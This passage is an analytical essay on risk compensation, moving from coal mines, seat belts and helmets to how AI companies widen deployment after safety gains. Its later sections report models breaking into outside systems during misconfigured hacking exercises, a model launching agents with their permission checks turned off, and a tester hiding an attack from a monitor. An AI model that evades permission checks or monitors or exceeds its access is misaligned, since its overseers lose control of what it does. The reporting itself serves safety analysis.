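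Hedlund's observation that people compensate less when somebody controls their behaviour therefore applies only to individuals. Strict rules in a mine can stop a miner from lighting a candle while leaving the owner free to dig into a more dangerous seam. Tight control over workers may even make this easier, because the owner can count on them to use the lamp properly.

Owners had some reason to be careful. Buddle said that nobody would insure a colliery, so an explosion could destroy a large investment. They had much less to lose from the deaths. When an explosion killed 95 people at Haswell colliery in 1844, the jury called it an accident, so the owners didn't have to compensate the families. The scientist Michael Faraday inspected the mine for the government and agreed with the verdict. James notes that Faraday found himself sitting on a bag of gunpowder near a naked candle there. The next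 year, Hansard records, 3,000 Durham miners petitioned Parliament about bad ventilation.

American employers had similar incentives. *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* reports that in about 1900, only around half of the families of workers killed on the job recovered anything, and those that did received about half a year's pay on average. That is roughly a quarter of a year's pay per death. An employer who could gain more than that by using a safety improvement to speed up production had little financial reason not to.

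Miners did get higher pay in return for the danger. Clark and Jacks estimate that the men who cut coal in the north-east earned more than twice as much as farm workers. But that ratio hardly changed between 1740 and 1869, so there is no sign that owners paid extra when they moved into gassier seams, though the estimates are too scattered to rule out a temporary rise.

An AI company is more like a coal mine owner than a driver. It can adopt a technique such as RLHF, earn more because of it, and decide what work to give the improved system, while customers and the public bear much of the danger. Its managers can conclude that a riskier deployment has become worth it, as Trammell's developer does, without feeling a false sense of security. Companies might therefore compensate even if experiments showed that individuals almost never do.

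Unlike a mine explosion, the worst AI accidents could also kill the people who run the company, so they have a reason for caution that colliery owners didn't have. But miners knew their work was dangerous and received higher wages for it, and most of the people an AI catastrophe would harm have no such agreement with the company.

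## Criticisms of the research, and whether its findings apply to AI companies

Many criticisms of risk compensation research are really about risk homeostasis, the theory that people hold their risk at a fixed target level. Gerald Wilde, a psychologist at Queen's University in Canada, developed the theory. He argued in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (1982) that the accident rate ultimately depends only on how much risk a population is willing to accept.

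### Wilde's thermostat

Wilde compared people to a thermostat that keeps a room at a set temperature. Drivers compare the danger they feel with the danger they will accept in return for the benefits of driving. If the road feels safer than that, they speed up or pay less attention, and if it feels more dangerous, they take more care. Their choices produce the year's accidents, which then affect how dangerous driving feels.

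In Wilde's view, a safety device lowers the accident rate only until people compensate by taking more risks, so the only lasting remedy is to make people want to take less risk.

*Accident Models* (2011), in the International Labour Organization's safety encyclopaedia, explains the theory with an imaginary cigarette that is half as deadly. If smokers hold back only out of concern for their health, they will smoke twice as much, and each smoker's risk will stay the same. More people will also start smoking and fewer will quit, so smoking will kill more people overall. But people will then give up other unhealthy habits that they enjoy less, so total deaths will return to their earlier level.

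In this theory, the risk per hour on the road, or per person per year, stays constant. The risk per kilometre can still fall a long way if people respond to safer roads by driving further and faster. Wilde also allowed for one kind of lasting error, in which people who consistently underestimate a danger go on taking more risk than they want to.

His best-known evidence is Sweden's switch from driving on the left to the right in 1967. Road deaths fell sharply and then returned to their earlier trend, after about 18 months by his account. He argued that drivers were careful while the change frightened them and relaxed when they found the roads less dangerous than they had feared. This is good evidence that fear makes people careful, but it doesn't show that they have a fixed target level of risk. Changing sides didn't make Swedish roads permanently safer or more dangerous, so almost any theory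 would predict a return to the old trend.

A Finnish experiment is a better test because the change was permanent. Researchers put reflector posts along 548 km of randomly selected road and compared it with 586 km that had none. Drivers went faster in the dark on roads with posts, and accidents per kilometre did not fall and, if anything, rose. This fits risk homeostasis, but it also fits the weaker claim that people sometimes offset all of a particular safety gain.

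### Falling death rates and a movable target

If people always return to the same level of risk, deaths per person should not fall for decades. Wilde pointed out that American road deaths per person showed no clear trend between 1927 and 1987, although deaths per kilometre fell to about a ninth of what they had been. Critics replied that the rate per person fell by 26% between 1966 and 1987 and by another 18% over the following decade, or about 39% in total. Wilde and his critics can both be right if the rate rose before it fell, but that would still mean it wasn't constant.

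Childproof medicine bottles are a similar case. Wilde said they had failed to reduce poisonings because parents became careless with them. In Canada, however, deaths from poisoning among young people fell by 47% in the 35 years after 1962, as the bottles became common. The bottles saved more than 700 children, according to an early American estimate.

Falling death rates don't prove that the devices caused the fall, because hospitals have also become better at saving injured people. Wilde could also say that the target level of risk has fallen, perhaps because people now expect longer and better lives. He made a similar adjustment for periods of high unemployment, when he thought people accepted less risk.

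A more basic problem with this defence is that nobody can measure the target separately from the accidents. Vrolix reports Elvik's complaint that Wilde did not explain in detail how people set their targets or how researchers could measure them. A defender can therefore say that the target stayed the same if deaths stay level after a new safety law, or that it fell if deaths fall.

Critics have also asked how drivers would know the level of risk that Wilde's theory says they hold steady. Few drivers read accident statistics, and most rarely see a serious crash. Wilde suggested that the mass media keep people informed. But for road deaths per person to stay level while people drove more every year, millions of drivers would have had to adjust their behaviour by just the right amount.

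Laboratory results have been mixed. In *Risk homeostasis theory*, Hoyes reports a driving simulator study in which people overcompensated in some aspects of their driving, and counts this as support for Wilde. In another simulator experiment, 24 people drove under different speed limits and different penalties for crashing. When the limit was higher and the fines for speeding were smaller, they drove faster but didn't crash more often. When crashing cost them more money, they crashed less often without slowing down. These results match what Wilde's theory predicts, but with so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest rise in crashes.

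### What is left when homeostasis fails

The case against homeostasis is strong, but it hardly counts against partial compensation. If every safety measure in a country lost a third of its effect because people became less careful, deaths would still fall year after year as the country added new measures. Even some of Wilde's harshest critics accept that drivers may go faster with better brakes or headlights, and Vrolix finds general agreement that road users adapt to certain safety measures.

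Complete and partial risk compensation are easy to confuse in a debate. In 2002, Wilde, Robertson and Pless argued for and against risk homoeostasis theory in *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety*. Barry Pless, an epidemiologist and professor of paediatrics at McGill University, published a longer rebuttal in 2016. He used the term "risk compensation theory" for both ideas and wrote that he failed to understand the distinction between complete and partial compensation. His main evidence was the long decline in deaths from injury, which counts against a full offset but cannot rule out a partial one.

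Pless accused believers in risk compensation of citing only the studies that suited them. He had a point, since Wilde had cited a study suggesting that airbags made people drive more aggressively, but not the many studies that found fewer deaths among drivers with airbags. But Pless's own paper was not a systematic review either. He set the Munich taxi experiment against a finding that motorcycles with ABS had 37% fewer fatal crashes, which says little about cars. He also wrote that nobody had run a real-life randomised trial, although his paper describes one involving French cyclists. (The Munich taxis were another.)

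Thompson (2002), in *Risk compensation theory should be subject to systematic reviews*, called for a more careful approach 14 years before Pless's rebuttal. Pless (2016), in *Correction*, apologised for inaccurate quotations from a bicycle helmet experiment that has become a well-known example.

### The helmet experiment

In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) told 80 people that a device on their heads would track their eyes while they used a computer. The researchers randomly assigned 39 of them to wear the device on a bicycle helmet and the other 41 to wear it on a baseball cap. The device didn't track anything, and nobody told the participants that the helmet was there to protect them.

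Participants then played a game in which each button press inflated an on-screen balloon and earned pretend money. The balloon burst at a random point between 1 and 128 presses, and a player who hadn't banked the money lost it. Each person played 30 rounds. On the balloons that didn't burst, people in helmets averaged 40.4 presses and people in caps 31.1, a difference that chance would produce about 1% of the time. People in helmets also scored higher on a questionnaire about thrill-seeking (23.2 against 18.8).

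The helmet gave no protection against losing pretend money. Gamble and Walker suggested that wearing it unconsciously reminded people of safety, which made them bolder in general. If they are right, protection against one danger could make people careless about a different one.

But the bolder players weren't worse off. If the balloon is equally likely to burst at any press, a player who always stops after *x* presses earns, on average,

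average earnings = *x* × (128 − *x*) ÷ 128

which is highest at 64 presses. Both groups stopped too early, and stopping at 40 earns about 17% more than stopping at 31. So the helmets probably helped people play better. Someone who takes more risk isn't necessarily making a mistake, and an experiment that measures only risk-taking can't tell the difference.

The effect itself may not be reliable. Gamble and Walker's explanation resembles social priming, in which a subtle cue changes people's behaviour, and other laboratories could not reproduce many famous priming results. Gamble and Walker said their result would have wider implications only if others replicated it in real settings.

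Tests with real bicycles differ too much from the balloon game to count as replications, but they suggest a smaller effect. In a Norwegian experiment, people who usually wore helmets rode downhill more slowly without them, while people who didn't usually wear one rode no faster with one. In the French trial, which filmed 587 cyclists, men rode 2.4 km/h faster with helmets and women rode no faster. The researchers thought the extra speed was unlikely to cancel the helmets' protection. Vertlib and colleagues cite a meta-analysis (a study combining the results of many others) which found that helmets had reduced injuries among cyclists, with limited evidence of any negative effects.

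### Behaviour is not the same as harm

HIV researchers have had a similar argument about PrEP, a medicine that people without HIV take to avoid catching it. Some researchers found that PrEP users caught other sexually transmitted infections more often, and called this risk compensation. Rojas Castro, Delabre and Molina (2019), in *Give PrEP a chance*, object that PrEP is meant to prevent HIV, so the relevant evidence is a loss of protection against HIV. They found no evidence that changes in behaviour had undermined that protection.

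People on PrEP are tested more often, so doctors find infections they would otherwise have missed. Similarly, an AI company that begins to monitor its models more closely may record more incidents even if the models behave no worse.

However, counting only HIV infections also has a drawback. PrEP doesn't protect against syphilis, so someone who stops using condoms because of it takes on a risk that won't appear in the HIV figures. Similarly, a technique that stops a model giving dangerous advice could encourage a company to let the model run software unsupervised, where the technique might not help.

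### Comparing different people

People who choose protection often differ from people who don't. In a survey of 1,779 Canadian skiers and snowboarders, those with helmets said they went more slowly than those without. Other studies found that skiers with helmets went faster. Either result could reflect the kind of people who wear helmets rather than any effect of helmets on speed.

Studying safety laws doesn't completely isolate how safety equipment changes behavior. One estimate is that American motorcycle helmet laws reduced crashes by 18–32%, which its author took as a sign that helmets made riders more careful, the opposite of risk compensation. But the laws may also have reduced crashes by putting some people off riding.

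The COVID-19 pandemic produced many experiments on risk compensation, because researchers can randomly decide who wears a mask. Millest, Saeed and colleagues (2024) reviewed 47 papers in *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours* and rated only nine as high quality. They found no consistent evidence for or against risk compensation. In 10 of 13 laboratory experiments, people kept less distance from someone in a mask, but in five of six field experiments, people kept at least as much distance with masks as without them.

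One of the laboratory experiments also measured how far apart people stood when masks were not involved. People kept about the same distance from someone in a mask but stood further from someone without one. A researcher who compared only the masked and unmasked conditions would have wrongly concluded that masks made people stand closer than usual.

Some studies relied on self-reports, and people can greatly overstate how well they follow health advice. In 12 studies, researchers asked only what people expected or intended to do. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* found some compensation, but described it as "at best partial".

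### Using the idea against safety rules

Some of the hostility to risk compensation comes from how people have used it. Opponents of train safety equipment made this kind of argument in the nineteenth century. Rojas Castro and colleagues list later cases in medicine, including the contraceptive pill, needle exchanges and the HPV vaccine. They think moral disapproval of sex was often behind the objections to HIV prevention. Bunk's *The Insidious Idea About "Safety" That Keeps Putting Us in Danger* follows the idea from seat belts to the pandemic, when some experts worried that each new measure would make the public reckless.

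The blog Pluralistic, citing the journalist Tim Requarth, says that Peltzman's ideas failed to stop seat belts but led to widespread repeals of motorcycle helmet laws and many deaths. Peltzman's study was useful to opponents of regulation, but it's hard to know how many legislators would have voted differently without it.

These criticisms don't disprove risk compensation, but they mean that anyone who wants to withhold a safety measure should show that people offset its benefit, not just that they might. An AI company that wanted to avoid a costly safety rule could easily claim that the rule would create a false sense of security.

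### What defenders say

Wilde's defenders can answer some of the criticism by saying that people adapt slowly. In his model, people take time to notice that an activity has become safer, so a study that ends after a year may record a safety gain that later disappears.

A loss like that would be hard to detect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a device immediately cuts deaths by 10%, that better hospitals and roads reduce them by a further 3% a year, and that riskier driving gradually cancels the device's whole benefit over the next ten years. Deaths would then fall by about 2% a year instead of 3%. To notice the difference, a researcher would have to know, to within a percentage point, how fast deaths would have fallen anyway.

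Defenders of the theory can reasonably reply that people take time to adapt, but they can't use this reply every time. Anderson and colleagues studied decades of American seat belt laws and still found fewer deaths among vehicle occupants. The increase in run-off-road crashes among cars with anti-lock brakes shrank over the years, when slow adaptation should have made it grow. If defenders always say that adaptation hasn't happened yet, no result can count against the theory.

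Wilde also used the success of rewards for safe behaviour to support his theory. The ILO Encyclopaedia cites a review of more than 120 evaluations of workplace safety schemes, in which rewards and recognition generally worked better than engineering improvements, selecting safer employees or disciplinary action. Wilde argued that rewards lower the amount of risk people want to take. But workers could respond to a bonus without having a target level of risk. They may also hide minor injuries to keep the bonus, although deaths are hard to hide.

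Partial compensation is easier to defend. Its defenders can point out that an average may hide people who compensate a lot, like the men in the French trial, and that many studies were too small to detect an offset of 10% or 20%. But they still need positive evidence, because failing to rule out an offset doesn't show that one exists.

### Hedlund's four factors and an AI company

Hedlund tried to explain the mixed results by asking when people are likely to compensate. His four factors are whether people notice the safety measure, whether it affects them, whether they have a motive to change their behaviour, and whether they are free to change it. He expected no compensation if any of these was absent. If all four are present, compensation is possible, but the factors don't predict how large it will be.

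The table applies his questions to a company that has adopted a dual-benefit technique.

| Question | What there is evidence for | What is a matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company notice the gain? | It does for the failures it measures. OpenAI found that GPT-5's unsafe answers about biology were less harmful than o3's. | Whether those measurements reflect the chance of a catastrophe |
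| Does the gain affect the company? | The product improves. Contractors strongly preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's. | How much safer the managers feel |
| Does it have a motive to change? | Wider use of a better model can bring in more money. | How far worries about safety were holding it back |
| Is it free to change? | It has chosen for itself when to release many of its models and what to let them do. | How much laws, customers and staff would restrain it |

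The first three answers look more like those for antilock brakes than those for seat belts. They would be more convincing if researchers had used Hedlund's factors to make successful predictions, but he based the factors mostly on past research on individuals. If Gamble and Walker's result is real, it contradicts the first factor, because their participants responded to a helmet without thinking of it as safety equipment.

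Risk compensation may also work differently in a company than in one person, because the researchers who notice a safety gain may have no say over releases, while the managers who decide on releases may see only a summary of the results. Compensation could be weaker if news of the gain never reaches those managers, or stronger if the summary leaves out the researchers' doubts.

The motive is the hardest to judge because, as a commenter told Trammell, compensation depends on whether the company was holding back because of the danger. One of Elvik's factors, which Vrolix describes, is similar but concerns driving. Widening a narrow road makes drivers speed up if they had slowed down because it was narrow, but not otherwise. There is good evidence that companies have held back particular models over safety concerns, but a few cases don't show how much faster companies would generally go without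 those concerns.

A company's freedom to compensate depends on whether anyone controls the behaviour that would use up the safety gain. A law that requires tests before release may leave a company free to run ten times as many copies afterwards or to give the model more access to customers' computers. So even strict regulation may not tightly control the company in Hedlund's sense.

### Does the argument prove too much?

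In 2024 two alignment researchers, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind and Joe Collman, argued about whether risk compensation should influence which safety research people do. One of their examples was debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge their answers. Collman's best guess was that research on debate did more harm than good. He feared that debate would not really work against the most serious dangers, but would persuade intelligent and fairly careful people that it did. He admitted that he might be wrong, and mainly wanted researchers to take the question seriously.

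Shah objected that the same argument would imply that most safety work in other fields had been harmful. According to Shah, people in those fields had mostly ignored risk compensation, and accidents had still become less common.

Part of their disagreement was about definitions. For Collman, risky actions included no longer pushing for stronger safety measures or international agreements. Shah called that opportunity cost, and thought safety research had little effect on it. The definition of risk compensation used here includes a company dropping a planned safeguard because a weaker one has reassured it. A government that never passes a law because it feels reassured is a separate problem, though it could be just as serious.

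Shah is right that most fields have become safer overall, which is strong evidence against the claim that safety work usually backfires. It is weaker evidence about a particular technique. NHTSA's long-term analysis estimated that ABS had a net effect close to zero on fatal car crashes, and the Davy lamp did not reduce the recorded number of mining deaths in its first 18 years. A field can become safer even if some of its inventions achieve little, and Collman was asking which inventions to work on.

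The record also includes measures that limited people's ability to offset a safety gain by taking more risks. Engineers may not have thought much about compensation when they designed a safer car, but its drivers still had to obey speed limits and drink-driving laws. Without those laws, drivers might have offset more of the benefit.

Shah also argued that if feeling safer makes the AI industry more reckless, feeling less safe should make it more careful. But he thought that if everyone stopped working on AI safety tomorrow, companies would develop more capable systems at nearly the same pace. Collman agreed that the most reckless companies wouldn't slow down. He was thinking of a future in which governments or companies had coordinated well enough to restrain them, because he expected a catastrophe otherwise. In that future, he thought, the people in charge would be careful enough to respond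 to evidence, so false reassurance could do real damage.

That answer defends Collman's argument but narrows it mainly to what safety research might do in a better-coordinated future. It gives less reason to expect harm while competition determines the pace of development. Shah's test is also incomplete, because a company can develop models at the same speed and still be more careful about where it deploys them.

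### Designers and regulators instead of drivers

Collman also thought Shah's comparison with drivers who wear seat belts was about the wrong people. Collman was worried about AI companies and governments, which correspond to car designers and regulators, rather than careless users, who correspond to drivers.

There is some historical evidence that organisations take more risk when safety improves. Mine owners opened more dangerous seams, and NASCAR's organisers loosened the rules as the cars became safer. But nearly all the careful experiments studied individuals. If the reassuring seat belt results don't apply to companies because companies are too different from drivers, then the alarming results from taxis in Munich and cyclists in France don't apply either. Collman accepted this point, and said that we can learn almost nothing about AI from simple comparisons with other fields.

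Shah agreed that such comparisons are often poor, but thought reasoning from first principles was often worse. He also complained that Collman had listed many ways AI is unusual without explaining why they would lead to more risk compensation.

### When perceived risk falls further than actual risk

Collman answered that almost everything depended on one difference. With AI, he expected safety research to sometimes reduce the perceived risk far more than the actual risk, by fixing known failures and missing others. People may also overestimate some dangers, but extra caution about those doesn't protect them from the dangers they have missed.

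The traffic researcher Klebelsberg made a similar argument about roads in 1982. According to Vrolix, he thought safety decreased whenever people's sense of safety grew by more than their actual safety. For instance, better visibility at a junction can encourage drivers to cross so much faster that accidents increase.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a technique cuts the danger of each use by 20%, but the company believes it has cut the danger by 80%. If the company then increases use by 25%, the total danger is unchanged, though the company believes it has fallen by 75%.

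| | What the company believes | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk before | 100 | 100 |
| Total risk after, with use unchanged | 20 | 80 |
| Total risk after, with 25% more use | 25 | 100 |
| Offset rate | 6% | 100% |

The company estimates that it has given up a tiny part of the safety gain, but it has given up all of it. Collman's argument would therefore hold even if companies responded to feeling safer as weakly as drivers did in the seat belt studies, so Shah can't refute it just by showing that companies respond weakly.

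The argument requires a large gap between belief and reality, and neither man measured one. Such gaps do occur with other technologies. Pedestrians may have trusted painted crossings too much, and some miners didn't know that a draught could make a Davy lamp dangerous. In AI, Ren and colleagues found that many safety benchmarks mostly tracked capability, so a company that relied on them could easily overestimate its progress. This shows that the mistake is possible, but not whether companies overestimate their safety gains by a factor of four, as in the table, or by a tenth.

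Safety research can also make a company more careful. Showing that a model deceives its testers raises the perceived risk without making the model more dangerous, so a company that is at all responsive will take more care. Collman preferred research that he thought would expose deeper problems and show that nobody yet had a solution to them. His reasoning therefore supports changing the mix of safety research more than doing less of it.

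In Wilde's model, accidents correct people's mistaken estimates of risk. An AI company will soon hear from its customers if a coding assistant keeps deleting their files. But the company could not learn from a catastrophe that ended human control over AI, although smaller, similar incidents might give some warning.

Collman made a similar distinction himself. For smaller disasters, such as those involving misuse of an AI system, he thought the experience of other fields was a much better guide, and he expected research on debate to do more good than harm.

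## What AI companies have done after safety improvements

Shah and Collman relied mostly on analogies because companies seldom explain why they gave a model more freedom. Anthropic did explain in April 2026, when it published safety findings on its new model, Claude Mythos Preview.

### The mountain guide

In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, by a significant margin and on almost everything the company could measure. It also said that the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released.

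Anthropic explained this by comparing the model to a mountain guide. A careful, experienced guide can put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because people hire experienced guides for harder climbs and those guides can take them to more dangerous places.

*What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, gives the shorter answer that more capable models can do more harm if they fail. In the climbing comparison, this accounts for the guide's skill but not for the clients' decision to try a harder climb because they trusted the guide, and only that decision can be risk compensation.

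Anthropic said its own staff had found the model more reliable and better aligned than any before it, and that they "accordingly have come to use it quite broadly". They often gave it more access than earlier models and checked on it less often. This directly describes the last two links, since Anthropic thought the model was safer and used it in riskier ways because of that.

Anthropic staff used Mythos Preview for research, security work and training other models, including tasks that would take a human specialist hours or days. Anthropic had listed six ways a misaligned model could lead to disaster, such as sabotaging safety research or copying itself to an outside server. It concluded that the model had enough access to attempt most of the steps, so it couldn't rule out any of the six for lack of access.

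### Capability or trust

Anthropic did not estimate how much of the added risk came from the model's skill and how much from the extra freedom. An invented example shows the two effects separately. An older model misbehaves ten times a month. The new one misbehaves a quarter as often, but it is better at getting round restrictions, so each incident does three times the harm. Staff then give it more access and check it less, which doubles the harm.

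| | Incidents a month | Harm per incident | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| New model, used like the old one | 2.5 | 3 | 7.5 |
| New model, with more access and fewer checks | 2.5 | 6 | 15 |

Harm would have fallen by 25% if staff had treated the new model like the old one. It rose by 50% instead, so the offset rate is 300%. But what Anthropic published is also consistent with the new model's skill having made each incident eight times as harmful. In that case, total harm would have doubled to 20 with no change in how anyone used the model, and none of the increase would be risk compensation.

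Some of the company's other remarks suggest that both played a part. It thought a disaster of this kind was very unlikely if people closely reviewed an AI's work, and more likely if the AI did substantial technical work with little oversight. It also said that capability had jumped more since the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, than between earlier releases.

People would also delegate more to a model that reliably gets work done even if it were no safer, and the timing suggests that usefulness mattered a lot to Anthropic's staff. They were already using early versions of Mythos Preview extensively before some of its most effective alignment training, and the company had shared those versions with some outside testers. All the severe incidents Anthropic observed involved these early versions. The later training can't have caused use that had already begun, although it may have encouraged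 staff to extend it.

Anthropic rated the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models", even after improving its monitoring. So the company judged that the risk went up while alignment improved. A rating in words isn't enough to calculate an offset rate. The same pattern appeared in June with Claude Sonnet 5, a cheaper model that was not at the frontier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model rated its alignment risk as very low, but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models.

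### From about 150 organisations to the public

Anthropic at first withheld Mythos Preview from the public because it could help hackers. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026) reports that about 150 organisations received it. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that the company released a public version less than three months after it had considered all existing safeguards inadequate.

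That version was Claude Fable 5. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic kept for approved users, but adds extra classifiers. These are separate AI systems that look for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, or for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival model. When they flag a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers it. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a general way to get past the safeguards, and they found none in over 1,000 hours. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

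| Public release | Main change in access or safeguards | Anthropic's rating of alignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| None (Mythos Preview, April 2026) | Selected organisations only | Very low, but higher than before |
| Fable 5 (June) | Anyone could use it, with classifiers | Very low |
| Fable 5.1 (September) | Fewer false alarms, and anyone could search source code for security flaws | Low |
| Fable 5.2 (November) | Lower price, and more people could apply for Mythos | Low |

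Here the safeguards clearly affected the decision to release the model. Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to release a model of this class once it had strong enough protection against misuse, and in June it said it had that protection. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the same reason for making the later model available to everybody. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that without the safeguards, users who disliked the restrictions would have had to keep using Opus rather than getting an unrestricted Mythos.

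The classifiers make Fable a worse product because they also block harmless questions, including most questions about biology when it launched, so they are not a dual-benefit technique. Anthropic still had a strong commercial reason to build them, since they allowed it to sell a model it would otherwise have kept from most customers. A safeguard can therefore lead to riskier deployment even if it lowers performance.

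An offset rate is hard to work out for this release. If Anthropic had added the classifiers but kept access to the same 150 or so organisations, the classifiers would have prevented very little misuse, because few of those organisations were likely to attack anyone. So it makes more sense to compare total misuse before and after the release. If a public release attracted 1,000 times as many would-be attackers, the classifiers would have to stop 99.9% of their attempts to keep misuse at its old level. But the public also includes people who use the model to fix security flaws, and some attackers could have used a rival's model instead.

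The classifiers also did little about misalignment, which a public release spreads to many more places. Fable 5 was no better aligned than Mythos Preview, and Mowshowitz reads the system card as rating it slightly worse. He also reports that Anthropic considered two more ways the model could cause a disaster, including by undermining research at other AI developers. It had not considered these in April because the public had no access then. So protection against one danger allowed a release that increased exposure to another, much as PrEP can reduce the risk of HIV while other infections spread.

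Anthropic then loosened some of the restrictions. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch. This isn't necessarily risk compensation, because a more accurate classifier can allow more harmless requests without allowing more harmful ones. Anthropic also allowed everyone to search source code for flaws, which is a clearer relaxation because attackers want to find those flaws too. Even so, it kept a wider safety margin than it had for Claude Opus 5, because Fable 5.1 was better at hacking.

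### Relaxing the limits on ChatGPT

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a similar explanation in October 2025. In a post on X, quoted in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT boss claims to have now 'mitigated' mental health issues with AI*, he wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about users' mental health, and that this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without such problems. He said OpenAI had now "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues" and had new tools, so it would safely relax the restrictions in most cases.

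Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025) adds that OpenAI planned to give ChatGPT more personality and, from around December, let it write erotica for age-verified adults. These were plans, so they are better evidence of how OpenAI justified its decisions than of what later happened to users.

Altman's reasoning matches the last two links. OpenAI had kept ChatGPT below its performance ceiling because of a danger, believed the danger had fallen, and planned to move closer to the ceiling. But he also said that OpenAI should "treat adult users like adults", which is a reason to allow erotica even if nothing had become safer. OpenAI had commercial reasons too. Axios wrote that the change could help it sell subscriptions, and Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'*, noted that rivals such as Elon Musk's xAI already offered more sexually explicit content.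 If OpenAI would have relaxed the rules anyway, the new tools made the change less dangerous but didn't cause it.

The people protected by OpenAI's new tools may not be the ones who faced more risk from a less restricted ChatGPT. The Nightly's *OpenAI's ChatGPT will soon allow 'erotica' for adults in major policy shift* reports that the tools appeared to be safety features and parental controls introduced the month before in response to concerns about young users. Parental controls would not protect a 40-year-old with delusions who was using the less restricted version.

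Altman said the relaxation would be safe, but his post gave no figures. Whether he was right depends on how the new tools compare with the old restrictions. Suppose ChatGPT would have 100 harmful conversations a day without either. The restrictions prevent 60 of them, and the tools prevent half of whatever remains.

| | Harmful conversations a day | Offset rate |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions only | 40 | |
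| Restrictions and tools | 20 | 0% |
| Tools, with restrictions half as effective | 35 | 75% |
| Tools only | 50 | 150% |

Removing the restrictions completely would backfire here, even though the tools work. With the partial relaxation, users would be slightly safer than before, but OpenAI would have used up most of the benefit. (OpenAI said "most cases", so it did not plan to remove every restriction.)

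### Coding agents that no longer ask permission

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files and runs commands on a computer. A cautious user can approve each risky command, but then has to stay at the keyboard. One alternative is a sandbox, a closed-off environment where the agent can do little damage. Another is an automatic check by a second AI system, which reads each proposed command and blocks the dangerous ones. Anthropic includes such a check in the "auto mode" of Claude Code, its coding agent. The company said in April that it used either a sandbox or the auto-mode check for its most autonomous internal work.

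In this case, one safeguard replaces another. Suppose an agent attempts 100 harmful commands a month, and the people who approve its commands catch half of them, so 50 go through. The company then adds an automatic check that catches 80% of the harmful commands that reach it. If people kept approving commands as well, only 10 would go through. If the check replaces them, 20 go through, and the offset rate is 25%. But agents that don't have to wait for approval can do more work. If they do two and a half times as much, 50 harmful commands go through again, and the offset rate is 100%. Some of that extra work would be a response to convenience rather than safety, so not all of the lost benefit would strictly be risk compensation.

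The evidence on how well the automatic safeguards work is mixed. As of April, Anthropic had not tested its sandboxes or auto-mode check against the six disasters on its list. It thought Mythos Preview could probably get past at least one of these safeguards, because the model had got past earlier versions for harmless reasons.

In the summer, Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into real companies' systems during hacking exercises. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but somebody had set up the exercises wrongly. Anthropic later found that the auto-mode check would have blocked two of the three incidents it had studied in depth; the classifiers on Fable 5 would have blocked all three. The models were running without their usual safeguards, so the incidents show how badly a model can behave without them but aren't evidence that auto mode failed.

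Mythos 5.1 also sometimes got round the checks in ordinary use at Anthropic, in very rare cases by launching other agents with their permission checks turned off. The company detected this and similar workarounds in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, and said the model was trying to finish its task. If agents produced 10 million outputs a month, a rate just below 0.01% would still mean nearly 1,000 cases.

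Human approval is also imperfect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how automated monitors flagged some faulty training exercises, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms. Someone who approves hundreds of commands a day may stop reading them. The worse people are at approving commands, the less safety a company loses by automating the approvals.

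Anthropic also has an automated system that reviews agents' work after the fact and passes the most worrying cases to researchers, who look at about 50 a week. When Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by accident, the system's first stage flagged the incidents, but the second stage did not pass them on. An outside tester from the evaluation group METR found a way to hide an attack that the system almost never caught. Anthropic thought its model was unlikely to discover this method on its own.

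These safeguards may not have caused the increase in autonomy. Anthropic said that by early April 2026, its use of autonomous agents had already outgrown its older methods of controlling access and monitoring. It then moved staff to improve security. If agents became more autonomous because they were useful, and the safeguards came later, then the safeguards made a change that was happening anyway less risky. It would be risk compensation only if at least some people let their agents work alone because the checks existed. That is plausible for anyone who turned on auto mode instead of approving commands, since the check makes auto mode seem safe enough to use.

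### Safeguards as a condition of release

Anthropic's decision to release Fable 5 once its safeguards were ready followed the company's framework for catastrophic risks, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy commits Anthropic to testing its models against danger thresholds and publishing the results. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar frameworks.

A model crosses Anthropic's CB-1 threshold if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It crosses the higher CB-2 threshold if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had crossed CB-1 but not CB-2, and released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

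Under a framework like this, a safety improvement leads by design to a release that adds risk. Suppose a company will release a model only if the chance of disaster is at most 1%. Its new model has a 5% chance, so the company holds it back. Engineers then develop safeguards that cut the chance by 80%, to 1%, and the company releases the model, raising the risk from zero to 1%.

Defenders of the approach would compare this with a company that had no such rule and released the model at 5% risk. The rule makes a company wait until the risk has fallen to a level it set beforehand. It also gives the company a reason to pay for safeguards that don't improve performance, as Anthropic did with its classifiers. And if researchers improve the safeguards further, the company doesn't have to let the risk rise back to the limit. A model that could pass at 1% might reach 0.5% and be ready for release when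 the company has no riskier model waiting.

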